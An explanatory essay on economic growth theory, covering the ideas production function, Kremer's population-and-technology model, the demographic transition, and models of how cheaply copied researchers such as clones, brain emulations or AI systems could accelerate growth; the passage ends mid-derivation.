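# Economic growth if skilled researchers could be copied cheaply

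## How research drives growth and why population has set its pace

Most economists who study growth attribute the long rise in living standards to new ideas produced by people who look for them. So far, a society that wants more researchers has had to raise and train them, which takes two decades or more, and people in rich countries no longer have more children as their incomes rise. If skilled researchers could be copied cheaply, as duplicated people, digital minds or AI systems, a society could spend its output directly on more research, and growth might accelerate, perhaps a great deal.

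Whether cheap copies of skilled researchers would speed up economic growth depends on how scarce talent is, how hard new ideas are to find, what else research needs and how quickly discoveries reach production. The argument starts from a claim in growth theory that, over the long run, the number of people doing research sets the pace of technological progress. The American economists Paul Romer and Charles Jones gave this claim its modern form, and Romer shared the 2018 Nobel memorial prize in economics for his part.

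### Why ideas differ from other goods

Economists call ideas non-rival because one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for others. A tractor, by contrast, can plough only one farm at a time. Jones (2019) gives the example of oral rehydration therapy in *Paul Romer*, a review of Romer's work. Somebody had to discover that minerals, salts and a little sugar, dissolved in water in the right proportions, save children who would otherwise die of dehydration. Treating another million children takes more salt and sugar, but the discovery does not have to be made again.

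Because a design can be reused, doubling every input to production can more than double output. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, imagined a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineers' time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive. One factory with 100 workers then makes 100,000 drives a year, or 2 million megabytes of storage. (Romer wrote trillions, but this unit error doesn't affect the ratios.) A second factory with another 100 workers can use the same design, bringing the total to 4 million. If the firm had instead spent 20,000 hours designing a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories would make 6 million megabytes a year, so doubling every input, including design work, would triple output.

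Income per person depends on the number of machines per person but on the total stock of ideas, because everyone can use the same idea at once. A million workers need a million computers, but the spreadsheet program they all use only has to be written once. Adding car workers therefore increases the number of cars but not the number per worker, while adding researchers increases the stock of ideas available to everyone.

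Romer contrasted designs with skills such as the ability to add, which are tied to a human body. A person who can add cannot be in two places at once, and training a second person costs as much as training the first. A researcher's know-how is therefore rival, even though the resulting discoveries are not. Cheap copying would cut the cost of the second researcher.

### The ideas production function

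Economists write the link between research and progress as an ideas production function:

growth of A = θ · R^λ · A^(−β)

A is the technology level, meaning how much output a given amount of labour and capital yields, and the left-hand side is its percentage growth per year. R is the number of effective researchers, meaning how many researchers of a standard quality would supply the same total research effort. θ (theta) is a constant for how productive research is in general.

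The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much the growth rate rises when more researchers work at the same time. At λ = 1, doubling the researchers doubles the growth rate. At λ = 0.5, it raises the growth rate by only 41%, because some of the added researchers duplicate others' work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder further progress becomes as technology advances. At β = 3.1, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate that a given number of researchers can produce by a factor of about 8.6.

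From this equation one can work out how fast technology grows in the long run. Suppose R grows at a steady rate n. The growth of A can hold steady only if R^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β, since one pushes growth up and the other pulls it down. R^λ rises at λ times n, and A^β rises at β times the growth of A. Setting the two equal gives

long-run growth of A = λn/β

The economy also moves towards this rate by itself. If A grows faster than λn/β, the difficulty of new ideas rises faster than research effort and growth slows. If A grows more slowly, the reverse happens.

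If λ = 1, β = 3.1 (close to estimates for the whole US economy) and n = 1% a year, technology grows by 1% ÷ 3.1, or about 0.32% a year, and takes about 215 years to double. In the simplest version of the model, where output per worker is proportional to A, income per person grows at the same rate.

Neither θ nor the number of researchers appears in the formula. A one-off doubling of researchers speeds growth for a while and leaves technology about 25% higher than it would otherwise have been, but it does not change the long-run growth rate. The faster growth can last a long time. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) calculates how long an economy growing at 2% would take to get halfway back to a long-run rate of 1%. The answer is 14 years if β = 3 and 203 years if β = 0.2.

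As long as researchers are human, making them better cannot substitute indefinitely for adding more of them. If each year of education makes a researcher 5% more productive, twenty years of education raise each researcher's productivity by a fixed multiple and no further. For quality to grow exponentially, a child whose parents had twice as much skill would have to learn twice as much from each hour of school, and Jones finds essentially no evidence of that. Population can grow exponentially because people reproduce in proportion to their numbers, so population growth is the only lasting source of growth in the model.

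### Romer's assumption and Jones's objection

Romer's own, simpler equation made the growth rate of A proportional to the skilled labour in research, which amounts to setting λ = 1 and β = 0. A fixed research staff then produces the same percentage growth for ever, and anything that draws more skilled people into research, such as a subsidy, raises the growth rate permanently.

Romer acknowledged that "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result of the model". He made this assumption partly for convenience and partly because he saw no sign in recent history that research opportunities were diminishing. He also held the population and the total stock of skills fixed, so his model does not cover what happens to growth when the research workforce keeps expanding.

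The number of scientists and engineers doing research and development in the United States had grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s, with no corresponding rise in productivity growth. Romer's equation implies that productivity growth should have risen about fivefold too. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, used this kind of evidence from the industrialised countries to reject the prediction. He proposed a modified model, known as semi-endogenous growth theory, in which the long-run growth rate depends on population growth. In this model, a research subsidy makes people richer than they would otherwise have been but does not permanently raise the growth rate.

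Setting β to zero also makes Romer's deepest point, the non-rivalry of ideas, inessential to growth. Constant effort then yields constant growth by assumption, so, as Jones pointed out in his review of Romer's work, living standards would keep rising even if knowledge were an ordinary rival good like machinery. With β above zero, non-rivalry is essential, because a growing number of researchers can produce growing income per person only if everyone shares the stock of ideas.

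Some theorists tried to keep β at zero by applying it to each product line or firm separately. If the number of product lines grows along with the workforce, research per line stays constant, and so does the growth rate. Jones replies that ideas also seem to get harder to find within single technologies and firms. The evidence for that needs its own examination, but a model with β at zero for the economy as a whole does not fit the postwar data.

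### Where American growth came from

GDP per person in the United States has grown about 2% a year for some 150 years, whereas the example above gave 0.32%. Jones reconciled the two figures by breaking American growth since 1950 into its components.

| Source | Percentage points a year | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| More education per worker | 0.5 | Years of schooling level off |
| More of the population in work | 0.2 | The share cannot exceed 100% |
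| Better matching of people and resources to uses | 0.3 | Nothing remains to correct |
| More of the workforce in research | 0.7 | The share cannot exceed 100% |
| Population growth | 0.3 | Lasts while population grows |

Capital relative to output contributed nothing to growth. Population growth accounts for roughly a sixth of growth (Jones rounds it to 20%), and the rest comes from changes that can happen only once. Average schooling rose from about 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century. The proportion of Americans in employment rose from around 55% to 62%, mostly because women took paid work. Jones (2002) found that the share of American workers doing research and development tripled between 1950 and 1993, though only to a little over 0.75%. When such changes run out, growth in the model falls to about 0.3% a year.

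This accounting is less precise than the table makes it look. Jones attributes 1 percentage point of growth to new ideas and splits it between a growing population and a growing research share. The split depends on how strongly ideas respond to researchers, which he doesn't know. He assumed a response of one third (λ/β in the notation above) and multiplied it by labour force growth of 1% a year, which gives population about 0.3 points. A response of one half would have given it 0.5. He also says he pencilled in the figure for better matching, which rests largely on falling discrimination against women and Black Americans. Shares and years of schooling have upper limits whatever the correct figures are.

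Schooling has already levelled off among younger Americans, and research employment is growing more slowly. In the United States, its growth fell from 3.4% a year between 1981 and 2003 to 2.1% between 2003 and 2018. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, growth fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Adding China and Russia nearly removes the slowdown (3.2% to 3.0%, counting from 1991), but Jones is unsure how much Chinese research was advancing the frontier and how much was catching up with it.

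Countries use ideas from abroad, so the research workforce that matters for a country's growth includes everyone whose ideas reach it. For most countries, that means most of the world's researchers. Luxembourg, for example, uses ideas from everywhere, so its growth need not keep pace with its own population.

### When more output meant more people

For most of history, population grew because technology improved. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* describes a feedback loop in which more ideas lead to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas.

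In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) turned the loop into a testable model. In the model, farmers work a fixed amount of land. When a better technique raises output, people have more surviving children, and the population grows until income per person falls back to the level at which growth stops. Technology therefore determines the size of the population. Each person also has the same small chance of inventing something, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to the population. Together, these two relationships make the population's growth rate proportional to its size.

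This is much faster than exponential growth. An exponentially growing population doubles at regular intervals, whereas in Kremer's model each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the formula gives an infinite population at a finite date. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had fitted such a curve in 1960 and predicted, presumably as a joke, that the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

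Kremer compiled estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. Population growth averaged less than 0.00073% a year before 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then until the year 1, and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. It reached 2% in the 1960s. Regressing growth on population over 37 periods, he found that each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more annual growth, and that population size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth. That figure falls to 62% when longer periods get more weight, as they should. Kremer noted that the calendar year explained almost nothing, which suggests that the correlation isn't just a result of population and growth both rising over time.

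His other test used a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between several inhabited regions, nearly ending contact among them until about 1500. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions, which could feed more people at the start, should have advanced faster.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 (million) | People per km² |
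|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 |

The technological ranking in 1500 followed land area exactly. The Americas had cities, agriculture and elaborate calendars, while Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles, and had lost their ancestors' ability to make bone tools. Tasmania was isolated for 10,000 years, the longest isolation on record according to Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*. On Flinders Island, which is smaller still, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculated that if technology were unrelated to initial population, the four regions whose populations survived would fall in this order by chance one time in 24,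 and all five regions one time in 120.

The comparison is suggestive and does not require knowing the world's population in 3000 BC, but it is a single ranking of a handful of places. Larger landmasses also have more plants and animals to domesticate, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of having more inventors from the effect of having more species to work with. Kremer's model also fits the order of the places better than the size of the differences between them. When he set it to match population density in the Old World, it gave the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometre, less than a sixth of his estimate of the actual figure.

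### The dispute over the historical data

Kremer took most of his population figures from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Guinnane (2021) reviewed the atlas in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* and concluded that its figures before 1500 are little more than guesses for most countries. McEvedy and Jones gave 35% of countries the same growth between the years 1 and 1000. For every year before 1900, they assumed that Afghanistan had half the population of Iran. They also preferred their world total for the year 1 partly because it was a better fit for the rising curve they expected.

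Kremer had anticipated some of this. He argued that random errors would bias the data against his hypothesis, because a population figure that is too low makes the growth that follows look too high, so small populations appear to grow quickly. If the compilers had filled gaps by assuming steady exponential growth, they would also have hidden any acceleration. He got similar results from three other sets of estimates. But Guinnane shows that the errors in the atlas are not random, and that its world totals agree with earlier ones largely because of how they were constructed, so the other data sets support Kremer's result less than they appear to.

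Garfinkel (2020) made the most direct attack in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*. He reported that Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC ultimately derive from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. He accepted that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. A single jump from slow to fast growth fits the data at least as well.

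Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, agreed with Garfinkel that the data from the year 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use. An error of 50% in the population of the year 1 would erase the apparent acceleration. He thought that without these data we mostly fall back on our priors, which should favor continuous acceleration because it needs fewer parameters than a series of separate jumps and because growth did accelerate after 1500, where the records are good. David Roodman, who had modelled the same history for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, objected in a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that growth need not be strictly proportional to the size of the economy to accelerate. Its rate only has to rise with size. He estimated that the growth rate of world output rises with output to the power of 0.55, whereas in Kremer's simple model the growth rate of population rises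 with population to the power of 1. He granted that the acceleration may have come in episodes.

Better archaeology would also not settle whether Kremer's model predicts accelerating growth, because that depends partly on β. His simple version sets β at zero. In his general version, population growth is proportional to population raised to the power λ minus β times the share of land in output. With λ = 1, β = 1 and a land share of one third, the power is two thirds and growth still accelerates. With β = 3.1, the power is almost exactly zero and growth is ordinary exponential growth. A land share of 0.1, which Kremer considered once he included capital, raises the power to about 0.7. Kremer's own calculation implied a β of only 0.6, but it treated postwar productivity growth of 2% a year as permanent, and on Jones's accounting most of that growth was temporary.

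Cold Takes calls the historical record a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth, which seems generous for anything before 1500. Ancient population figures cannot show that the loop produced a steady acceleration over ten thousand years. Jones's case that researchers drive growth rests on twentieth-century data, so it does not depend on the ancient figures.

### The demographic transition

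The loop broke at the link from output to population. Kremer extended his model to explain why. People can have children only so fast, so once technology improves quickly enough, population cannot keep up and income per person begins to rise. Rising income leads to more surviving children when people are poor, but to fewer once they are richer. Economists have several theories about why it leads to fewer: time spent on children costs more when wages are high, parents choose more education for each child, and women's earnings rise relative to men's. Demographers call the change from large families to small ones the demographic transition. World population growth peaked at 2% a year in the 1960s and has fallen since. Output has kept growing, but families no longer respond by having more children who could become inventors.

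The population of many countries is set to fall. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself. Jones reports that between 2015 and 2020 the average was 1.3 in Italy and Spain, 1.4 in Japan, 1.7 in China and in the high-income countries as a group, and 1.8 in the United States. It was 2.2 in India and 2.5 worldwide.

If the number of researchers shrinks along with the population, the ideas production function has a bleak solution. Progress does not merely slow; technology approaches a ceiling that it never passes. When researchers decline at a steady rate η (eta) and technology starts out growing at rate g, the ceiling is today's level multiplied by

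(1 + βg/(λη))^(1/β)

With λ = 1, β = 3.1, technology initially growing at 1% a year (g) and the population shrinking at 1% a year (η), technology ends up 58% above its starting level. Halving the rate of population decline raises that to 89%. Under Romer's assumption that β is zero, a 1% decline still makes technology level off at about 2.7 times its starting level. Living standards then stagnate while the population shrinks towards zero, an outcome Jones calls the empty planet.

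The result holds only if the number of researchers keeps falling forever, and that number need not start falling as soon as the population does. Fewer than 10 million of the world's more than 7 billion people work as full-time researchers, or one or two in every thousand. Countries could keep raising that share for a long time, and Jones acknowledges that the temporary sources of growth might last another 50 or even 100 years.

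## What it would mean to copy a researcher

A shrinking population would matter much less to technological progress if a society could copy its researchers. A copy is a new worker who starts with the skills and knowledge of an existing one, human or machine, without the years it takes to raise and train a person. The copy and the original need not stay identical, and in most proposals they diverge as soon as their experiences differ.

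### How copying differs from births, tools and partial automation

Copying produces a working researcher at once, and whoever pays for the copy can choose which researcher to copy. Population growth also produces researchers, but slowly, and very few of the people born go into research.

Better tools make existing researchers more productive, but somebody still has to use them. If new software lets every scientist do three times as much, effective research effort (R) triples, but tripling it again requires either still better software or three times as many scientists. If researchers can be copied, society only needs to pay for more copies. Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, made a similar distinction in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He described a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, runs them through robots or human assistants, and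 invents new methods, whereas he wrote that many biologists think of AI as a way to analyse data.

Partial automation is harder to tell apart from copying. Suppose a project takes 40 hours of a scientist's time, and a machine can do 35 of them. The scientist can then take on up to eight times as many projects. Beyond that, extra machines add nothing, because each project still needs five hours of the scientist's time. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, the economist Robin Hanson modelled the same change across a whole economy. In his model, computers at first do only the few jobs they suit best, which raises the wages of people doing the rest. Eventually computers do most jobs, and wages can fall along with computer prices.

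One way to tell copies from tools is to double the number of machines, along with any equipment they use, while keeping the number of people fixed. If research effort roughly doubles, the machines are copies, though progress may rise by less because copies can duplicate each other's work. If effort hardly changes because people still have to do the remaining tasks, the machines are tools, even if they are very capable.

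### The Duplicator

The simplest version of copying is an imaginary machine that Holden Karnofsky borrowed from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* for *The Duplicator*, a 2021 post on his blog Cold Takes. Calvin walks in and two identical Calvins walk out. Karnofsky assumed that the machine can make any number of copies of an adult, with memories intact, as the person is now or was at some earlier date. The copies function normally, but each has a "noticeable cost".

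Copies of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel prize for the gene-editing method CRISPR, could run the experiments she has no time for. Other copies could move into physics or computer science and work with those who stayed in biology. Karnofsky used the machine to argue that copying would restore the old feedback loop between output and people. The thought experiment is useful because it changes only the time and effort it takes to produce another skilled adult.

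### Genetic clones

Genetic cloning looks like the realistic form of the Duplicator. In *Cloning the mentat*, the science writer Razib Khan (2012) proposed making many clones of John von Neumann, a mathematician legendary among his colleagues for his brilliance. Khan wanted many because he thought chance had played some part in that brilliance. *Taking Clones Seriously*, an online forum post, called for a study of what cloning von Neumann or a gifted living researcher would cost and achieve. Nobody has yet cloned a human, and cloning a dead one would be harder still because current methods appear to need an intact cell nucleus.

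Cloning a researcher doesn't meet the definition because it takes too long. A clone of von Neumann born tomorrow would know no mathematics, and would need parents, schools and perhaps 25 years before doing any research. Gwern, in *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, complains that science fiction treats clones like AIs copied in a computer, when they are "identical twins separated in time". Cloning is therefore a form of population growth in which each child is more likely to be talented. It also wouldn't restore the link from output to people, because somebody would still have to bear and bring up each child.

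The clones might also be less able than the original. A commenter on *Taking Clones Seriously* assumed that von Neumann's intelligence was five standard deviations above average and that genes explain 80% of the variation in intelligence, and calculated that about 12% of his clones would match him. That figure is too high because the comment puts the average clone at 4.47 standard deviations. If luck explains the other 20% of the variation, the average clone keeps 80% of the original's lead, or 4 standard deviations, and only about 5% of clones would match him. That is still far more than the 1 in 3.5 million expected in the general population.

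Scientific achievement depends on personality and motivation as well as intelligence. Gwern suggests that genius may require a very particular combination of genes. This would explain why people like Napoleon rarely have children who equal them, and it would mean that a clone is more likely than a child to match the original person. There is little evidence either way, because identical twins are rare and outstanding achievement is hard to measure.

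### Brain emulations and digital people

A brain emulation would be a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Engineers would scan the brain, identify its cells and connections, and run a model of each one. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared this to moving a program to a new kind of computer, which a programmer can do without understanding how the program works as a whole. Once the model exists, a copy of it needs no upbringing or professional training. The number of copies could grow as fast as factories could build hardware to run them, if somebody paid for it. Hanson suggested that a copy might borrow money to buy its own hardware and repay the loan from its wages.

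Karnofsky pointed out in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* that emulations, unlike Duplicator copies, could run faster or slower than a human brain. They could also make hundreds of temporary copies of themselves to try different approaches to a problem, then keep and copy the most successful one. Hanson told the journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that most emulations would descend from a few hundred unusually productive humans.

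Nobody is close to doing this for a human. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem. No method can yet record every spike from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in a worm. The cost of mapping a neuron and its connections has fallen from about $16,500 in the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace.

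An emulation also needs more than a wiring map. In September 2026, people used a new map of the male fruit fly's nervous system to make videos of virtual flies playing computer games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explained that the map gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strength or delay, and that nobody has uploaded a fly.

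Training an AI system to imitate a scientist would be easier but would produce a poorer copy. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if someone asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent one. A model trained on a chemist's papers would likewise lack whatever the chemist knew but never wrote down.

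### A country of geniuses in a datacenter

AI systems can avoid this difficulty because they don't have to be copies of anyone in particular. A company trains one system to do research and then copies it. Amodei calls the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he repeated his definition of this kind of AI. It is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and thinks roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, which can work separately or together. Some groups of copies may have extra training for particular tasks.

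The 2026 essay also describes a hypothetical country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel prizewinner. That is more than five times the number of full-time researchers in the world today.

The research group Epoch AI estimated how many digital workers OpenAI could already run in October 2025. It put the company's output at about 19 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in a working day, so OpenAI's output would be equivalent to that of 80 million workers. But GPT-5, the company's leading model at the time, needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for programming tasks that take a human an hour, which lowers the figure to between 2.4 million and 24 million. Epoch AI settled on 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that the model could do, so it measures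 the available computing power, not how many complete researchers OpenAI could have copied.

| | Duplicator | Genetic clone | Brain emulation | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per copy | A noticeable fee, then human living costs | Pregnancy, upbringing and education | Hardware, power and a share of the scan | Hardware, power and a share of the training |
| Delay before useful work | Almost none | 20 years or more | Almost none once hardware exists | Almost none once hardware exists |
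| Knowledge at the start | All that the original knew | None | All that the original knew when scanned | All that the trained system learned |
| Running speed | Human | Human | Adjustable, at a price | Roughly 10–100 times human, in Amodei's definition |
| Variety among copies | Identical at first, then diverging | Same genes, different lives | Identical at first, from perhaps a few hundred originals | Identical unless given further training |
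| What limits their number | Output to pay for them | Pregnancies and families | Hardware, money and willing originals | Chips, electricity and money |

### How cheap a copy has to be

A copy is cheap, in the sense that matters for growth, if it produces more than it costs to make and run. Ignoring interest, the condition is

value of work per year > running cost per year + (cost of making the copy ÷ years of work) + (cost of the original ÷ (number of copies × years of work))

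The cost of the original is the cost of the scan or the training, which somebody pays once no matter how many copies are made. Hanson used a similar calculation to predict wages in an interview for Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* He predicted that competition would push the pay for each job down to about the hardware rent plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies.

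Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a researcher's work is worth $200,000 a year. A company spends $10 billion on training an AI system that can do this work, runs a million copies and replaces the system after two years. Each copy's share of the training cost is $5,000 a year. Each copy also needs $60,000 of hardware that lasts four years, or $15,000 a year, and $10,000 a year for electricity and upkeep. The total is $30,000 a year, so each copy produces $170,000 a year more than it costs and pays for its hardware in about four months. With only 1,000 copies, each copy's share of the training cost would be $5 million a year, far more than its work is worth. The project breaks even at about 29,000 copies.

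The Duplicator does worse on these assumptions. In Karnofsky's numerical example, a person produces one unit of output a year and a duplicate costs ten units, or $2 million for this researcher. If the duplicate's food and rent cost $60,000 a year, it would need about 14 years to repay its price. A scientist duplicated at 35 could do so before retiring, but a clone would still be at school after 14 years because it would have to grow up first.

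These calculations hold the value of each researcher's work constant, but a million new researchers would probably lower it, as Hanson's prediction about wages implies. A discovery can also be worth more to society than to the company that made it, because many people may benefit without paying the company. And the hardware may have better uses. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* describes an AI laboratory whose progress depends on computing power for experiments. If a digital researcher has no better ideas than the best human on the staff, the laboratory should run no copies and keep the computers for experiments.

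AI can already do some tasks cheaply. Epoch AI calculated that GPT-5 could do an hour's debugging for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Because that trend is for a fixed level of performance, it does not show what a system good enough to replace a researcher would cost when it first appeared.

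Running a copy faster does not make its work cheaper, because Hanson estimates that an emulation running at twice the speed needs hardware costing twice as much. But results arrive sooner, and one mind working ten times as fast duplicates less work than ten minds working separately. Hanson also notes that a copy that works for eight hours and then ends would use a third as much hardware per working hour as one that rests for the other sixteen, though ending copies to save hardware is an obvious moral problem if they are people.

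### Copies that fall short

Some copies would start with a researcher's knowledge but be unable to learn on the job. Hanson observed that people learn most jobs mainly by watching and working with colleagues. A new member of a laboratory finds out which instrument gives bad readings and which experiment failed last year, and a copy that forgot this every evening would have to relearn it every day. Learning is one of a researcher's skills, so such a copy would be incomplete, but it could replace a researcher on tasks short enough to finish before it forgot. Written notes would help. A company could also retrain one copy on everybody's results and then copy it. If it did so once a year, the copies' knowledge would be six months out of date on average. Epoch AI thinks that millions of digital workers who pooled their experience could build up knowledge much faster than humans do.

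A copy may also be excellent at some research tasks and bad at others. If every project needs a task it can't do, it is a tool rather than a substitute for a researcher, and the number of humans still limits the work. But a gap matters only if all the available copies share it. A system that is good at proofs but bad at programming can work with one that has the opposite strengths. Copying would probably arrive one field at a time, since a mathematician can do nearly everything on a computer but an archaeologist has to excavate sites.

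A copied chemist without a laboratory would keep the original's expertise but get little done. Amodei similarly notes that an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. The AI systems he describes have no bodies, but they can order materials, operate laboratory equipment through a computer and direct human assistants. Manual skill, unlike equipment, is part of the researcher, so a copy of a brilliant experimenter that has no hands has lost part of what made the original worth copying. Hanson expected the first emulations, with crude eyes and fingers, to find work in fields such as mathematics and novel-writing. Karnofsky considers the lack of a body a minor problem, because digital people could design robots to mine metals and build computers, and so increase their own numbers. That would require robots good enough for mining and manufacturing, which copying a mind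 does not by itself provide.

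## Why cheap copies could make growth accelerate

If a copied researcher produces more value than it costs, people will want to pay for many of them. The extra researchers would improve technology, but growth would accelerate, meaning that its percentage rate would keep rising, only if each round of progress funded enough new research to make the next round faster.

The argument that cheap copying would do this has five premises:

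1. Researchers produce ideas, and more researchers produce more ideas.
2. Ideas raise output.
3. Output can buy copies of researchers.
4. New ideas do not become harder to find so quickly that the extra researchers fail to keep up.
5. No other input, such as land, energy or human labour, holds the process back.

The first two premises describe today's economy, and cheap copying would restore the link between higher output and more people, which the demographic transition broke. The premises about ideas getting harder to find and about other inputs are matters of degree, so evaluating the argument requires numerical estimates. Even if all five premises are true, growth might speed up only slowly, so they don't establish that growth would be explosive, meaning about ten times as fast as in today's richest economies.

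### A hundred people with a copying machine

Karnofsky illustrated the argument with a community of 100 people who produce 100 units of output a year. Every 10 units is enough to make one copy of a person, and the 100 people have five new ideas a year, which raise productivity by 5%. In the second year, 110 people produce 1.05 units each, or 115.5 units. That is enough for 11.55 more people (counting fractions), so in the third year about 122 people produce 134 units.

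Karnofsky's text does not specify whether productivity keeps rising by 5% a year or rises faster as more people have ideas. The table shows both cases and a third in which ideas become harder to find at the rate β = 3.1. The figures are in units of output per year.

| Year | No copying | Copying, productivity up 5% a year | Copying, ideas in proportion to people | Copying, ideas in proportion to people but harder to find |
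|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 105 | 116 | 116 | 116 |
| 3 | 110 | 134 | 135 | 134 |
| 5 | 122 | 183 | 189 | 180 |
| 10 | 155 | 439 | 607 | 409 |
| 15 | 198 | 1,235 | 6,429 | 1,062 |
| 20 | 253 | 4,236 | 8 billion | 3,351 |

Growth accelerates in every version with copying. When productivity rises by a steady 5% a year, output growth rises from 15.5% in the second year to 30% in the twentieth, because each person produces more while the price of a copy stays at 10 units. When ideas rise in proportion to the number of people, output reaches 8 billion units in the twentieth year. When ideas get harder to find, output grows much less than that, but its growth still accelerates. Productivity growth falls from 5% to about 4.1% by the eighth year, then rises again as the number of people grows faster, and output is growing 28% a year by the end.

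The example makes several assumptions that favor copying. Taken literally, it has the community spending everything it produces on copies, with nothing left to eat. If the community spent only a fifth of its output on copies, the number of people would grow by 2% in the first year rather than 10%. The community also needs no land. Most importantly, the copies do every job, including producing the output that pays for more copies.

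### One large increase in researchers

The simplest case is a society that copies its researchers once and then stops. Suppose it multiplies the number of researchers by m, after which the number grows at its old rate. In the ideas production function,

growth of A = θ · R^λ · A^(−β)

growth is steady only when R^λ and A^β rise in proportion. The copying multiplies R^λ by m^λ, so A^β must eventually rise by the same factor. Taking the root gives

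long-run increase in A = m^(λ/β)

With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, ten times as many researchers eventually make technology about 2.1 times as good as it would otherwise be. A thousand times as many make it 9.3 times as good, and a million times as many make it about 86 times as good. In each case, growth then returns to its old long-run rate (0.32% a year in the earlier example).

A single burst of copying could still, in principle, produce explosive growth for a while without any lasting acceleration. A tenfold increase in the number of researchers raises growth from 0.32% to 3.2% at once, and growth is still 1.7% after ten years and about 0.5% after a century. Taken literally, the equation implies that a millionfold increase would improve technology almost twentyfold in the first year, but it ignores the time experiments take.

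### Copies that only do research

Now suppose society keeps buying copies with a fixed share of its output, but the copies do only research. Human workers produce everything else. Output is then

Y = A · N

where N is the number of human workers. If a copy has a constant price, the number of researchers is proportional to output, and so to A · N. Putting this into the ideas production function gives

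growth of A = constant · N^λ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, better technology raises the growth rate of technology, and growth accelerates. If λ is less than β, better technology lowers it, and growth settles where the two influences balance. N^λ rises at λ times n, the growth rate of the human workforce, and the drag rises at (β − λ) times the growth of A. Setting them equal gives

long-run growth of A = λn/(β − λ)

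(If λ and β are exactly equal, growth still rises, but only because the human workforce does.)

With λ = 1, β = 3.1 and n = 1%, technology grows by 1% ÷ 2.1, or about 0.48% a year, compared with 0.32% without copying. It doubles in about 146 years instead of 215. This faster growth comes on top of a one-time gain from the first copies. But growth does not explode, because doubling technology doubles output, which pays for twice as many researchers, while further progress becomes 8.6 times as hard. Growth also still depends on a growing human workforce. If the workforce stopped growing, technological growth would fade towards zero however many scientists society could copy.

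Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, discusses a similar model by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, in which machines do all the research and people make all the goods. With λ = 1, the condition is again that growth rises without limit if β is below 1 and slows if β is above 1. Davidson nevertheless expects fully automated research to lead to explosive growth, mainly because automating a job is itself a research problem, so copied researchers would work out how to automate the production of goods. They might, but growth would then accelerate because machines had also taken over the rest of the economy.

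Growth could also accelerate if research made the copies cheaper. On these figures, the price of a copy would have to fall by a factor of more than 4.3 each time technology doubled. That seems far-fetched for duplicated people but less so for AI systems, which many researchers are already working to make cheaper.

### Copies that do every kind of work

The result changes if copies can also grow food, run factories, build houses and manufacture more copies. Some inputs, such as land, still cannot be multiplied. Let κ (kappa) be the share of production that relies on them. Then

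Y = A · L^(1−κ) · W^κ

where W is the fixed amount of land and L stands for all the inputs that output can buy, including copied workers and their equipment. If these inputs cost a constant amount to provide, L is proportional to Y. Substituting Y for L shows that Y^κ is proportional to A, so

Y is proportional to A^(1/κ)

When land matters little, a small improvement in technology supports a large increase in output. At κ = 0.1, doubling A raises output 2^10 times, or 1,024-fold, once the copies have multiplied. Research effort rises in proportion to output, which gives

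growth of A = constant · A^(λ/κ − β)

Growth therefore accelerates without limit in the model if λ/κ is greater than β, or

κ < λ/β

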